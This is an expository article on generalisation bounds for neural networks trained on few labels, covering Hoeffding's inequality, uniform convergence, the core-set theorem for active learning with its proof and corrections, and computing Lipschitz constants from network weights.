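# Generalisation bounds for neural networks trained on few labels: Lipschitz, weight-norm and distance-based arguments and their limits

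## What is bounded: loss on labelled points, on the pool and on new data

A generalisation bound is a mathematically guaranteed upper limit on a trained model's average error on examples not used in training. It is calculated from quantities available without testing the model, such as the number of training examples, the size of the model's weights or the distances between data points. The guarantee usually holds only with a stated probability, often 95%, because an unlucky sample can mislead any training method.

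Such guarantees are hard to obtain for neural networks. Networks used in practice often have more weights than training examples, in which case the classical estimates are vacuous, as Petersen and Zech point out in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2025). Scarce labels add to the difficulty. Unlabelled images or documents are often plentiful, but each label takes an expert's time. Someone who has only 20 or 200 labels would like to train on all of them, which leaves none for testing, so a bound that needs no test set would be useful. A bound can also help in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which points a person should label. If the bound depends on which points are labelled, minimising it gives a rule for choosing them.

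### The classifier and its loss

The model here is a neural network that sorts inputs into C classes. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, s₁ to s_C, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

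p_c = exp(s_c) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_C))

The network predicts the class with the largest p_c.

A loss function compares one output with one label and returns a number, zero for a perfect answer and larger for worse ones. The proofs need this number to have a maximum, L. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, has L = 1. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) uses the loss 1 − p in its experiments, where p is the softmax output for the correct class, and this also has L = 1. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, work with the Euclidean distance between the desired class probabilities and the softmax output, which never exceeds √2. Cross-entropy, the loss most people train with, is −ln p and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Sener and Savarese also train with it, but acknowledge that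 their theory does not extend to it. A network trained with cross-entropy can still have a guarantee on a bounded loss, provided the other assumptions hold for that loss.

### Three averages

Take a pool of n examples, drawn independently from one distribution, of which only m have labels. The same trained network then has three average losses:

- the training loss, its average over the m labelled points;
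- the pool loss, its average over all n pool points, labelled or not;
- the expected loss, its average over new examples from the same distribution.

Only the training loss is observable. Computing the pool loss would take the n − m missing labels, and computing the expected loss would take the distribution itself. Sener and Savarese connect the three with a decomposition:

expected loss ≤ |expected loss − pool loss| + training loss + |pool loss − training loss|

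The expected loss equals the training loss, plus the pool loss minus the training loss, plus the expected loss minus the pool loss. The bound follows because replacing the two differences with their absolute values can only increase the sum. For example, if a network has training loss 0.02, pool loss 0.30 and expected loss 0.31, the bound is 0.02 + 0.28 + 0.01 = 0.31.

Sener and Savarese treat two of these terms as small. The training loss is small because convolutional networks are flexible enough to fit their training points almost perfectly. They also assume a small gap between expected and pool loss, based on the observed success of such networks on visual tasks and an earlier analysis by Xu and Mannor. Their method aims to shrink the remaining term, the gap between pool and training loss. A small gap does not guarantee a low pool loss, since a network with a loss of 0.6 on both the labelled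 points and the pool has a gap of zero. The gap equals the pool loss only when the training loss is zero.

### The Lipschitz constant

To carry information from a labelled point to an unlabelled one, a proof needs a limit on how fast the loss can change in between. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is that limit, the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that causes it:

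Lip(f) = largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs x ≠ y

In one dimension, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. It is 3 for the function 3x and 1 for the ReLU. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because it keeps getting steeper, but between 0 and 1 its constant is 2. A function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant either, so most distance arguments can't use the 0–1 loss, which is why researchers prefer smoother losses such as 1 − p.

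Consider a classifier with a single input x and two classes, which gives the correct class the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−4x)). Its slope is 4p(1 − p), which is at most 1, so the loss 1 − p has Lipschitz constant 1. If the loss at a labelled point is 0.02, the loss at a point with the same label 0.1 away can be at most 0.12. The true loss there, on the side where the loss rises, is about 0.03, because the curve is nearly flat in that region. The Lipschitz constant comes from the steepest part of the curve, so distance bounds have this kind of slack at every point.

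Petersen and Zech note that any function passing through given data points has a Lipschitz constant of at least the largest ratio of output difference to input distance between any two of them. If two inputs 0.1 apart have target values 0 and 1, any function that fits both has a constant of at least 10, however it was trained. The constant also depends on the units of the input x. Measuring x in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies every distance by ten and divides the constant by ten, so only the product of the constant and a distance stays the same.

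### Hoeffding's inequality

Probability enters through a result that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let X₁, …, X_k be independent random numbers, each between 0 and L. Then for every ε > 0, the probability that their average falls short of its expectation by ε or more is at most

exp(−2kε²/L²)

Setting this equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the confidence term that recurs in nearly every bound:

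ε = L √(ln(1/δ) / (2k))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expectation exceeds the observed average by less than ε. With the same probability, the observed average exceeds the expectation by less than ε. Petersen and Zech state a version that covers both directions at once, which replaces 1/δ with 2/δ.

For losses, the result requires independent examples, a loss with a bounded range, and a network fixed before sampling. The proof multiplies the total deviation by a positive number s, takes the exponential, and applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be large in terms of its mean. Independence lets the mean of the resulting product split into a product of means. The bounded range keeps each factor below exp(s²L²/8), and choosing s = 4ε/L² gives the stated limit. Strictly, fixing the network before sampling is part of the independence condition, because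 if the network depends on the sample, its losses on that sample are no longer independent. The examples need not be identically distributed, which matters for pool points whose labels have different probabilities.

At 95% confidence and L = 1, the term takes these values:

| Sample size k | One direction | Both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

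Halving the term requires four times as many points, and reducing it to 0.05 in one direction requires 600. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the term for 20 points only from 0.27 to 0.34.

### Why a network's own training points do not qualify

Suppose coin flips decide the labels of 20 inputs. Any network fixed in advance has an expected 0–1 loss of 0.5, and its chance of getting all 20 labels right is one in 2²⁰, about one in a million. But training searches for weights that get all 20 right, and with a large enough network it finds them. The training loss is then 0 while the expected loss is still 0.5, a gap that would be very rare for a fixed network, according to the table.

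A theorem in Petersen and Zech's book shows that a network with one hidden layer of only 20 ReLU neurons can produce any 21 chosen values at any 21 distinct inputs. Such a network can therefore fit 20 training points perfectly and still output any value at another input. Zero training loss alone implies nothing about new data, so every bound must also restrict either how quickly the function may vary or which functions training can reach.

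*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes the failure in terms of bad datasets. A dataset is bad for a network if the network's average loss on it is far from its expected loss on new data. Bad datasets are rare for any fixed network, but each network has its own, and Hoeffding's inequality does not rule out that the training set is bad for the network trained on it.

### Informative and vacuous bounds

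If the loss never exceeds L, an upper bound of 3L is correct for every network, trained or not, so it gives no information about any particular one. Equilbey therefore defines a bound as informative when its value is below L; a bound that fails this test is usually called vacuous. An informative bound can still be weak. With ten equally common classes, random guessing has an expected 0–1 loss of 0.9, so a bound of 0.95 is informative but doesn't show that the network beats guessing.

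### Two routes around the problem

One way to bound the loss on the pool is to compare each unlabelled point with a nearby labelled one. If the loss has a small Lipschitz constant and the class probabilities also change slowly, a low loss at the labelled point implies a fairly low expected loss at its neighbour. Sener and Savarese's core-set theorem is based on this idea, and the main term of its bound grows with the covering radius, the largest distance from any pool point to its nearest labelled point.

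Hoeffding's inequality still has a place in this argument, on labels that training did not use. Equilbey spells out why. Once the inputs, the selected points and their labels are given, the trained network is fixed, and the n − m missing labels are independent of one another, each following the class probabilities at its own input. The selection rule must not have used those missing labels, a condition that random sampling and purely geometric rules both meet. The pool loss then exceeds its expectation, given all this information, by at most

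L √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The size of the pool, n, enters here, and m does not. For a pool of 10,000 the term is 0.012 whether 20 points have labels or 2,000. Sener and Savarese draw the consequence that a new label does not help their bound unless it reduces the covering radius. Nearly the whole burden falls on the distance term.

The guarantee covers only the pool. Extending it to new data requires bounding the gap between expected and pool loss, and how to do this depends on how the labelled points are chosen. If the m points are chosen at random, the other n − m examples are a fresh sample for the trained network, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average loss with k = n − m. A rule that spreads the labelled points evenly over the pool uses every pool input to choose them, so the trained network depends on all of those inputs and this argument no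 longer holds.

The other route controls a whole class of networks at once. Uniform convergence is a guarantee that training loss and expected loss are close for every network in a class simultaneously, so it also covers whichever one training happens to select. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) presents it as the simplest way to pass from a fixed function to a trained one. For a class of N networks, the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each and adds up the N failure probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, no network in the class has a gap larger than

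L √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

Here the sample size is m, because loss can be measured only on labelled points. The logarithm of N accounts for the search over the class, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). With 20 labels, 95% confidence and L = 1, the limit is 0.30 for a single network and 0.66 for a million. Real networks form far larger classes. A network with 1,000 32-bit weights has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, which gives a limit of about 23.5 at 20 labels. The limit drops below 1 only with more than 11,000 labels.

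Theorists therefore replace the count N with finer measures of a class's richness, such as Rademacher complexity, which is how well the class can fit random signs. Many of the resulting bounds depend on the size of the weights. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) gives a typical form, the norm of the weight vector divided by √m. If the norm is 10, this bound falls below 1 only with more than 100 labels. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) distinguishes between bounds that have one value for the whole class, bounds that vary with the individual network, as this one does, and bounds that use properties of the training algorithm.

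*Notes on Deep Learning Theory* describes a weakness of all uniform bounds. A single network in the class with low training loss and high expected loss makes the bound large, even if training on real data would never produce that network. The network that memorised coin flips is an example. One remedy is to restrict the class to networks that the algorithm can produce from realistic data. Another is to give up the guarantee for every network. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average loss of a random network, and it grows with the distance between that network's distribution and one fixed before seeing the data. Its sample size is also m when all the labelled points are used in the bound.

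## Bounding the loss by the distance to the nearest labelled point

The distance argument is easiest to follow for the nearest-neighbour rule, which has no weights and gives every point the label of the closest labelled point. Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and the labelled point x′ closest to a new point x has label 1. If label 1 has probability 0.9 at x′ and 0.8 at x, the rule is wrong at x with probability 0.2. Of this, 0.1 is the probability that a second, independent label at x′ would be 0, and the other 0.1 is the difference between the probabilities of label 1 at the two points.

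In *Active Nearest Neighbors in Changing Environments*, Berlind and Urner (2015) state this comparison as an inequality. For any fixed prediction, the chance of error at x is at most the chance of error at x′ plus the difference in class probabilities between the two points. That difference is small for close neighbours if the class probabilities have a small Lipschitz constant.

The chance of error at x′ does not fall as the distance shrinks. If label 1 has probability p there, two labels drawn independently at x′ disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which can be nearly twice the error of the best possible classifier. Cesa-Bianchi (2024), in *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor*, therefore bounds the rule's expected 0–1 loss by twice the smallest achievable loss, plus a term that vanishes as the number of labels grows.

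Berlind and Urner's results apply only to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the nearest labelled point. A neural network does not, and its loss can differ between x′ and x. Sener and Savarese therefore also compared the network's losses at the two points.

### The core-set theorem

A core-set is a small subset of a dataset that can replace the whole dataset in training. Here it is the set of m labelled points. Write λ for the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the input, with the label held fixed, and μ for the Lipschitz constant of the class probabilities. Sener and Savarese's theorem has six assumptions:

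- The n pool points and their labels are independent draws from one distribution.
- The loss has Lipschitz constant at most λ for every label.
- The loss always lies between 0 and L.
- The probability of each class has Lipschitz constant at most μ.
- Every pool point lies within distance r of a labelled point.
- The trained network has zero loss at every labelled point.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

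|pool loss − training loss| ≤ r(λ + μLC) + L √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Because the training loss is zero, the left-hand side is simply the pool loss.

If L = 1, C = 10, λ = 2, μ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the distance term is 0.1 × (2 + 0.5 × 1 × 10) = 0.7. For a pool of 10,000 points at 95% confidence, the confidence term is 0.012, so the bound is about 0.71. The class probabilities contribute 0.5 of the distance term and the network's loss contributes 0.2. Doubling r to 0.2 raises the bound to 1.41, which is vacuous. With these constants, the bound is informative only if r is below about 0.14.

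### The proof, step by step

Take an unlabelled pool point x whose nearest labelled point x′ is at distance d, which is at most r. Let η_c(x) be the probability of class c at x, and ℓ(x, c) the trained network's loss at x if the label turns out to be c. The expected loss at x, averaged over its unknown label, is

Σ η_c(x) ℓ(x, c), summed over the C classes.

**Swap the class probabilities.** Replace η_c(x) with η_c(x′). Each probability changes by at most μd, and each change multiplies a loss of at most L. Over C classes the error is at most μLCd, so

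Σ η_c(x) ℓ(x, c) ≤ Σ η_c(x′) ℓ(x, c) + μLCd

This is Berlind and Urner's inequality, extended from two classes to C and from errors to losses.

**Swap the loss.** Replace ℓ(x, c) with ℓ(x′, c). Each loss changes by at most λd. The weights η_c(x′) add up to one, so the weighted sum also changes by at most λd, however many classes there are:

Σ η_c(x′) ℓ(x, c) ≤ Σ η_c(x′) ℓ(x′, c) + λd

The remaining sum is the expected loss at the labelled point x′, and the proof sets it to zero. This requires the loss at x′ to be zero for every label that has positive probability there, not just the observed one. Equilbey explicitly assumes this. The assumption is equivalent to zero training loss only when each labelled point has a single possible label.

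The expected loss at x is now at most d(λ + μLC), and hence at most r(λ + μLC). Labelled points contribute nothing to the loss, so the expected loss averaged over the pool is also at most r(λ + μLC).

Given everything known after training, the losses at the n − m unlabelled points are independent and lie between 0 and L. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their sum exceeds its expectation by at most L √((n − m) ln(1/δ) / 2). Dividing this bound by n and replacing n − m with the larger n gives the confidence term in the theorem.

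The proof replaces d with r only in the averaging step. Before that step, each pool point has its own distance, which is why later authors could derive versions that use the mean distance.

### Where the number of classes enters

The factor C comes entirely from the first swap, where the proof assumes that every class's probability changes by the largest possible amount. Equilbey points out that this overcounts. The class probabilities sum to one at both points, so the total increase equals the total decrease, and only the increases can raise the expected loss.

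Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 at x′, and 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 at x. The absolute changes add up to 0.10, and the original argument charges 0.10L for them. The increases are 0.04 and 0.01, so the expected loss can rise by at most 0.05L. The same reasoning applies to any number of classes, and it replaces μLC with μLC/2. In the worked example the effect is large:

| Covering radius r | Bound with μLC | Bound with μLC/2 |
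|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 1.41 | 0.91 |

Even the halved term is a worst case. With ten classes, a point reaches it only if five classes each gain μd in probability and the other five each lose μd. If the label at x′ is certain, only one class can lose probability, and a different argument removes the factor that depends on the number of classes.

Sener and Savarese use the factor C to explain why their selection method was less effective on an image dataset with 100 classes than on two datasets with ten. That explanation is weak because the factor comes from how the proof adds up changes and may not describe how networks behave.

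### Which selection rules and distances qualify

The Hoeffding step holds only if the selection rule has not used the missing labels, a condition that Sener and Savarese do not discuss. Equilbey proves a lemma that makes this condition precise. The rule picks points one at a time, and each pick may depend only on the pool inputs, the labels already revealed, and random numbers independent of the labels. The missing labels then stay independent and keep their original probabilities.

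To prove this, fix a set A of points and suppose the rule selects exactly A. The rule has then read no labels outside A, so changing those labels while keeping the inputs, random numbers and labels in A fixed would not change the selection. Whether the rule selects A therefore depends only on the fixed quantities, and knowing that it did gives no information about the labels outside A.

The lemma covers random and purely geometric selection rules. It also covers uncertainty sampling, which selects points where the current network's predictions are least certain, because that network was trained only on labels already revealed. It does not cover an oracle rule that Sener and Savarese include as a comparison, because that rule uses the labels of the whole pool to favour points where the current network has a high loss.

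Suppose a rule uses the outcomes of 100 fair coin flips to select 20 heads. About 30 heads remain among the other 80 flips, whereas a rule that ignored the outcomes would leave about 40. Similarly, when a rule uses the labels to select points, the remaining labels no longer follow their original probabilities, and the average loss over them can differ from the value in the proof by far more than the confidence term.

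The theorem applies to any qualifying selection rule, including random sampling, with whatever radius the rule reaches. The distance can be any dissimilarity, meaning a non-negative function of two points that is zero when they coincide. Equilbey's proof compares only two points at a time, so it does not need the triangle inequality. The two Lipschitz conditions need to hold only between each pool point and its nearest labelled point, and only for the network that training produced.

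This freedom matters because Sener and Savarese's experiments use the Euclidean distance between activations in the network's last fully connected layer, not between raw images. Equilbey's version allows such a learned distance, but λ and μ must then hold for distances between activations. If the network gives the same activations to a pool point and its nearest labelled point, but their class probabilities differ, the distance is zero and no value of μ is large enough.

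### Choosing labels to shrink the radius

A new label lowers the bound only if it reduces r, so a label can shorten the distance from many points to their nearest labelled point without changing the bound.

Consider a pool of eleven points on a line, at positions 0 to 10, with labels at 0, 5 and 10. The points at 2, 3, 7 and 8 are all two units from the nearest label, so r = 2. Labelling the point at 2 leaves the point at 3 only one unit from a label, but 7 and 8 are still two units away, so r and the bound do not change. Labelling the point at 7 as well reduces r to 1, which halves the bound's distance term.

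Minimising r for a given number of labels k is the k-centre problem of choosing k points so that the largest distance from any point to its nearest chosen point is as small as possible. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A greedy algorithm that repeatedly labels the pool point farthest from its nearest labelled point reaches a radius at most twice the smallest possible one. Equilbey credits this guarantee to a 1985 paper by Teofilo Gonzalez.

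Suppose the greedy algorithm has chosen k points and some pool point is still at least ρ from all of them. Each chosen point was at least ρ from the earlier ones when the algorithm picked it, so these k + 1 points are all at least ρ apart. For any choice of k centres, two of the k + 1 points must share a nearest centre, and since they are at least ρ apart, one of them is at least ρ/2 from that centre. No choice of k centres can therefore have a radius below ρ/2. This argument uses the triangle inequality, so the greedy guarantee needs a true distance even though the theorem does not.

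If the greedy algorithm reaches r = 0.1 in the worked example, the best possible selection has a radius of at least 0.05, so perfect optimisation could lower the bound from 0.71 to no lower than 0.36. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, note that guaranteeing a radius within a factor below 2 of the best possible is NP-hard. The greedy algorithm is also fast, and their implementation took about 70 seconds to select 1,000 points from 3.3 million, each with 256 coordinates.

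Sener and Savarese then try to improve on the greedy solution. The smallest achievable radius lies between half the greedy radius and the greedy radius itself, so they search that interval, using an integer-programming solver to check whether a given radius is achievable. For 5,000 new labels in a dataset of 50,000 images, the greedy step took 2 seconds and the whole procedure about 360 seconds. The solver is allowed to leave one unlabelled point in 10,000 uncovered, so that a few outliers do not determine the radius. The theorem does not strictly apply with the resulting smaller radius, but the expected loss at an uncovered point is at most L, so these points together add at most 0.0001L to the bound.

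### From the pool to new data

The theorem covers only the pool. A bound on the expected loss must also allow for new inputs, some of which may lie farther from the labelled points than any pool point does.

When the labelled points are selected at random and training is ordinary supervised training, the unlabelled pool points can serve as new data. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 points in the worked example are selected at random and labelled. Hoeffding's inequality then applies twice to the other 9,800, once for their labels and once for their inputs. If each application may fail with probability 2.5%, each adds 0.014 to the bound, and the expected loss is at most 0.73 with probability at least 95%.

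Greedy k-centre selection rules this out because it removes the most remote inputs by design. Semi-supervised training, which also learns from unlabelled inputs and which Sener and Savarese use in some of their experiments, rules it out even if the selection is random. Neither practice weakens the guarantee for the pool.

A simple remedy is to set aside some unlabelled inputs before selection begins. If the Lipschitz conditions hold everywhere, the expected loss at any new point is at most the smaller of L and (λ + μLC) times the distance to the nearest labelled point. We can average this limit over the reserved inputs without labelling them. With 1,000 reserved inputs and L = 1, that average plus 0.039 is an upper bound on the overall expected loss at 95% confidence.

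Berlind and Urner bound the distance from a new point to labelled points. Their learner has labelled examples from one distribution and must classify points from another, with the same class probabilities at each input. It may request labels for some points of an unlabelled sample. Their selection rules ensure that every sample point either has a label or has at least k labelled points among its k′ nearest neighbours. For any new point x, let t be the distance to its k′-th nearest sample point. If at least k of the k′ nearest sample points have labels, x has k labelled points within t. Otherwise, one of them is unlabelled and must have k labelled points within 2t of it, so those points are within 3t of x. A dense unlabelled sample makes t small nearly everywhere, so new points there are close to labelled ones.

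The bound on the expected loss of the classifier has three parts. The first depends on the smallest loss any classifier could achieve. The second grows with the Lipschitz constant of the class probabilities and with the size of the cells into which the proof divides the input space. The third grows with the number of cells and shrinks as the unlabelled sample grows. Smaller cells reduce the second part but increase the third, and the number of small cells is very large when the input has many dimensions.

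de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2021), in *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation*, take a third way and control a whole class of networks at once. They restate the k-centre bound for the case in which the true labelling function belongs to the class and the network fits the labelled points exactly. Let K be the largest Lipschitz constant of any network in the class, and ρ the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the network's output. The expected loss is then at most

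2Kρr + 2ρ × (Rademacher complexity of the class) + a confidence term of order L √(ln(1/δ) / n)

The first term has a factor of 2 because the network and the true function agree at the labelled point and can change in opposite directions away from it. The Rademacher complexity is taken over samples of n points, not m, so a large pool of unlabelled inputs reduces it. The loss must still have a maximum.

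### Losses without a maximum

The core-set theorem uses the maximum loss L twice. L limits how much a change in class probabilities can affect the expected loss, and it bounds the range of the loss, as Hoeffding's inequality requires. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the theorem does not cover it.

Limiting the differences between a network's scores gives cross-entropy a maximum, but the resulting bound is of little use. If no two scores of a ten-class network ever differ by more than 17, its cross-entropy never exceeds 17 + ln 10, or 19.3. Setting L = 19.3 and keeping the other numbers in the worked example gives a bound of about 10.1. This is below L, so it is informative by the usual definition, but it is far above 2.3, the cross-entropy of a network that gives every class a probability of 0.1.

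Climaco and Garcke remove the maximum for regression, where labels are numbers. They assume that the average label changes slowly with the input, with Lipschitz constant μ. The error must have Lipschitz constant λ in the input and ν in the label, and it must be convex in the label. Their theorem limits the largest expected error at any unlabelled pool point:

largest expected error ≤ r(λ + νμ) + ν × (label noise) + (largest expected error at a labelled point)

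Label noise here is the largest average distance between a point's label and that label's mean. The proof makes the same two swaps as before, but L and C drop out because a small change in a numerical label changes the error only slightly, whereas changing a class can raise it by the full L. The proof also doesn't need Hoeffding's inequality, because the theorem concerns expected errors at given inputs rather than the average of the observed errors. Training error is a separate term in the bound and need not be zero.

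In an experiment illustrating the theorem, 1,000 points lie in a square, and a linear model learns the product of their two coordinates from 10, 30 or 50 examples. Greedy selection gave a lower bound value and a smaller maximum error than random selection. But the actual error under greedy selection soon levelled off, and the bound did not reflect this.

Lim and Kasim (2021), in *Reducing the Long Tail Losses in Scientific Emulations with Active Learning*, also adapt the core-set theorem to regression, but they keep both the maximum loss and the zero training loss. They replace C with V, the volume of the range of possible outputs. They argue that the term containing V is negligible for simulations with little noise, because V is then tiny. This is doubtful, since the term also contains the Lipschitz constant of the output's probability density. If the noise has width w in one dimension,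 V is proportional to w, but the density is a peak of height about 1/w, and moving the peak sideways changes the density at a rate of about 1/w². The product of V and the Lipschitz constant therefore grows like 1/w as the noise disappears.

Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, assume that inputs and labels lie within distance 1 of the origin, instead of assuming a maximum loss. The loss must be Lipschitz in both the prediction and the label, like the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The loss then can't exceed 1 plus the product of the norms of the two weight matrices. The proof bounds these norms during training, so the loss has the bounded range that Hoeffding's inequality requires. The activation functions must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU.

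Neither result extends to cross-entropy. When the label is written as a vector of class probabilities, cross-entropy changes with each entry at a rate of −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of that class, and this rate grows without bound as p approaches zero.

Nguwi and Privault's bound shrinks like 1/√n when the n test examples are independent of training. When they are not, it shrinks like n^(−1/(d_in + d_out)), where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. For images of 28 × 28 pixels and ten outputs, the exponent is −1/794, so halving the bound requires 2⁷⁹⁴ times as many examples.

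## Computing a network's Lipschitz constant from its weights

The distance bounds assume that λ, the Lipschitz constant of the trained network's loss, is known. Evaluating such a bound numerically requires calculating λ, or at least an upper limit on it, from the network's weights.

The usual calculation goes layer by layer. If one layer multiplies the difference between two inputs by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they multiply it by at most 6. Biases cancel when we subtract one output from another, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The product of the weight layers' constants, times a factor for the softmax and the loss, is therefore an upper limit on λ.

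Lipschitz constants depend on the norm we use to measure differences. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute entry, so the difference (3, 4) has size 5 in the Euclidean norm and 4 in the maximum norm. A proof can use either norm, but if it switches between them, it must account for the conversion.

### The lemma of Sener and Savarese

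Sener and Savarese calculate λ for the Euclidean loss in their theory. Let α be the weight sum, the largest sum of absolute input weights of any neuron, and D the number of convolutional and fully connected layers. (A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, a filter, at every position in an image.) Their lemma gives

λ = (√(C − 1) / C) × α^D

The softmax contributes the first factor and each layer contributes one α. Both steps contain an error.

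**The softmax factor.** The Jacobian of the softmax is the C × C matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the scores. Its entry in row i and column j is p_i(1 − p_i) if i = j, and −p_i p_j otherwise. The lemma's proof bounds how much the softmax can stretch distances by the Frobenius norm of this matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This step is valid, but the proof then wrongly takes the norm to be largest when every class has probability 1/C, where it equals √(C − 1)/C, or 0.3 for ten classes. If two classes have probability of about 1/2 each and the others have almost none, four entries have size about 1/4 and the norm is about 1/2. The lemma's factor is therefore right for two classes but too small for three or more. For 100 classes it is about 0.1, a fifth of the true value.

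Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that 1/2 is the exact constant in the Euclidean norm, the maximum norm and every p-norm in between. The absolute entries in row i of the softmax's Jacobian sum to 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most 1/2, and the largest such row sum is the stretching factor in the maximum norm. Because the matrix is symmetric, its column sums obey the same limit, and an interpolation inequality extends it to the other norms. With three or more classes, the softmax never reaches 1/2 in the Euclidean norm because it gives no class a probability of zero, but Nair measured a ratio of 0.49999995 with two scores of 0 and eight of −20. Many earlier papers assume a constant of 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary.

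**The weight sum.** The proof also contains the claim that a layer multiplies Euclidean differences by at most α. This is false for a layer that copies a single input to k neurons. Each neuron has one weight of 1, so α = 1, but a change of 1 in the input changes all k outputs by 1, which is a Euclidean change of √k. With 100 neurons, the layer multiplies differences by 10. Convolutional layers also routinely send one input to many neurons, because each pixel enters the sums at several positions and for every filter.

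A network with one input x and two classes, with scores x and −x, refutes the lemma. Here α = 1, D = 1 and C = 2, so the lemma gives λ = 0.5. The loss is √2(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)) is the probability of the correct class. At x = 0 the loss has a slope of size 0.71, which is larger than 0.5. Adding eight more classes with constant scores of −20 lowers the lemma's value to 0.3 but leaves the slope at 0.71.

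### A repair in the maximum norm

The sum of absolute weights is the right quantity for the maximum norm. If no input to a neuron changes by more than u, the neuron's weighted sum changes by at most u times the sum of its absolute weights, which is at most αu. ReLU and max-pooling, which passes on the largest value in a small window, do not increase the largest change. After D layers, each score has therefore changed by at most α^D times the maximum-norm distance between the two inputs.

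The last step is to get from the scores to the loss. Let the scores change in a direction v whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. The probability of class i then changes at the rate p_i(v_i − v̄), where v̄ is the average of the entries of v weighted by the class probabilities. The absolute values of these rates add up to the average deviation of v from its own mean, which is at most 1 for numbers between −1 and 1. The Euclidean length of a vector never exceeds the sum of its absolute entries, so the softmax step contributes a factor of at most 1:

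|loss at x − loss at y| ≤ α^D × (maximum-norm distance between x and y)

A finer argument lowers the factor to 0.71. The rates of change add up to zero, so the increases and the decreases each total at most 1/2, and the Euclidean length is at most √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.71. The two-class example reaches this value. For the loss 1 − p, which depends on only one probability, Nair's result gives a factor of 1/2.

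The maximum norm of a difference is never larger than its Euclidean norm, so α^D is also a valid constant for Euclidean distances between inputs. Convolutional networks therefore still satisfy the Lipschitz condition of the core-set theorem, with a factor of 1 in place of √(C − 1)/C.

Sener and Savarese measure distances between last-layer activations. If these activations are the scores, only the softmax lies between them and the loss, so λ is at most 1/2 whatever the weights are. But Sener and Savarese retrain the network from scratch after each round of selection, and the bound of 1/2 applies only to distances computed with the new network's scores, so the covering radius would have to be recalculated after training.

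### Weight sum, spectral norm and Frobenius norm

For Euclidean distances, the exact Lipschitz constant of a single weight layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. The Frobenius norm is easier to calculate and never smaller, so it can be used instead as an upper bound.

For example, a layer with two inputs and two neurons, one with weights 3 and 0 and the other with weights 4 and 5, has a weight sum of 4 + 5 = 9, a Frobenius norm of √(9 + 16 + 25) = 7.07 and a spectral norm of √45 = 6.71. The input difference (1, 1) becomes (3, 9), so its largest entry grows by a factor of 9 and its Euclidean length by a factor of 6.71, which means that neither the weight sum nor the spectral norm could be replaced by a smaller constant.

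Other layers put the three numbers in a different order:

| Layer | Weight sum | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, weights (3, 0) and (4, 5) | 9 | 6.71 | 7.07 |
| One input copied to 100 neurons | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 inputs passed on unchanged | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 576 inputs, 576 neurons, random weights | about 30 | about 2.8 | about 34 |

The random weights in the last row are independent normal variables with variance 2/576, a standard initialisation for ReLU networks. In such a layer, a neuron reaches its weight sum only if every input changes by the same amount, in the direction of its weight's sign. The spectral norm accounts for the fact that a single change to the inputs can't do this for many neurons at once. However, the weight sum is paired with the maximum-norm distance, which for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels can be up to 55 times smaller than the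 Euclidean distance paired with the spectral norm.

Any of these constants grows exponentially with depth if its value per layer exceeds 1. A weight sum of 2 in each of 16 layers, the depth of the network in Sener and Savarese's experiments, gives λ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, two images that differ by one step in one pixel are 0.0039 apart. The limit on the difference between their losses is then 257, although the loss never exceeds 1.41. Even for this pair, the limit is informative only if α is below about 1.4. A weight sum of 2 is modest, as the random layer shows. The product of the spectral norms of 16 such random layers is about 17 million before training begins.

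Sener and Savarese remark that α can be made arbitrarily small without changing any predicted label, but doing so raises the training loss, which their theorem assumes to be zero.

### How far norm products exceed the true constant

A network's real Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than the product of its layers' spectral norms. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has spectral norm 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every positive input unchanged, and their real constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up, after the ReLUs, with the direction the next layer stretches most.

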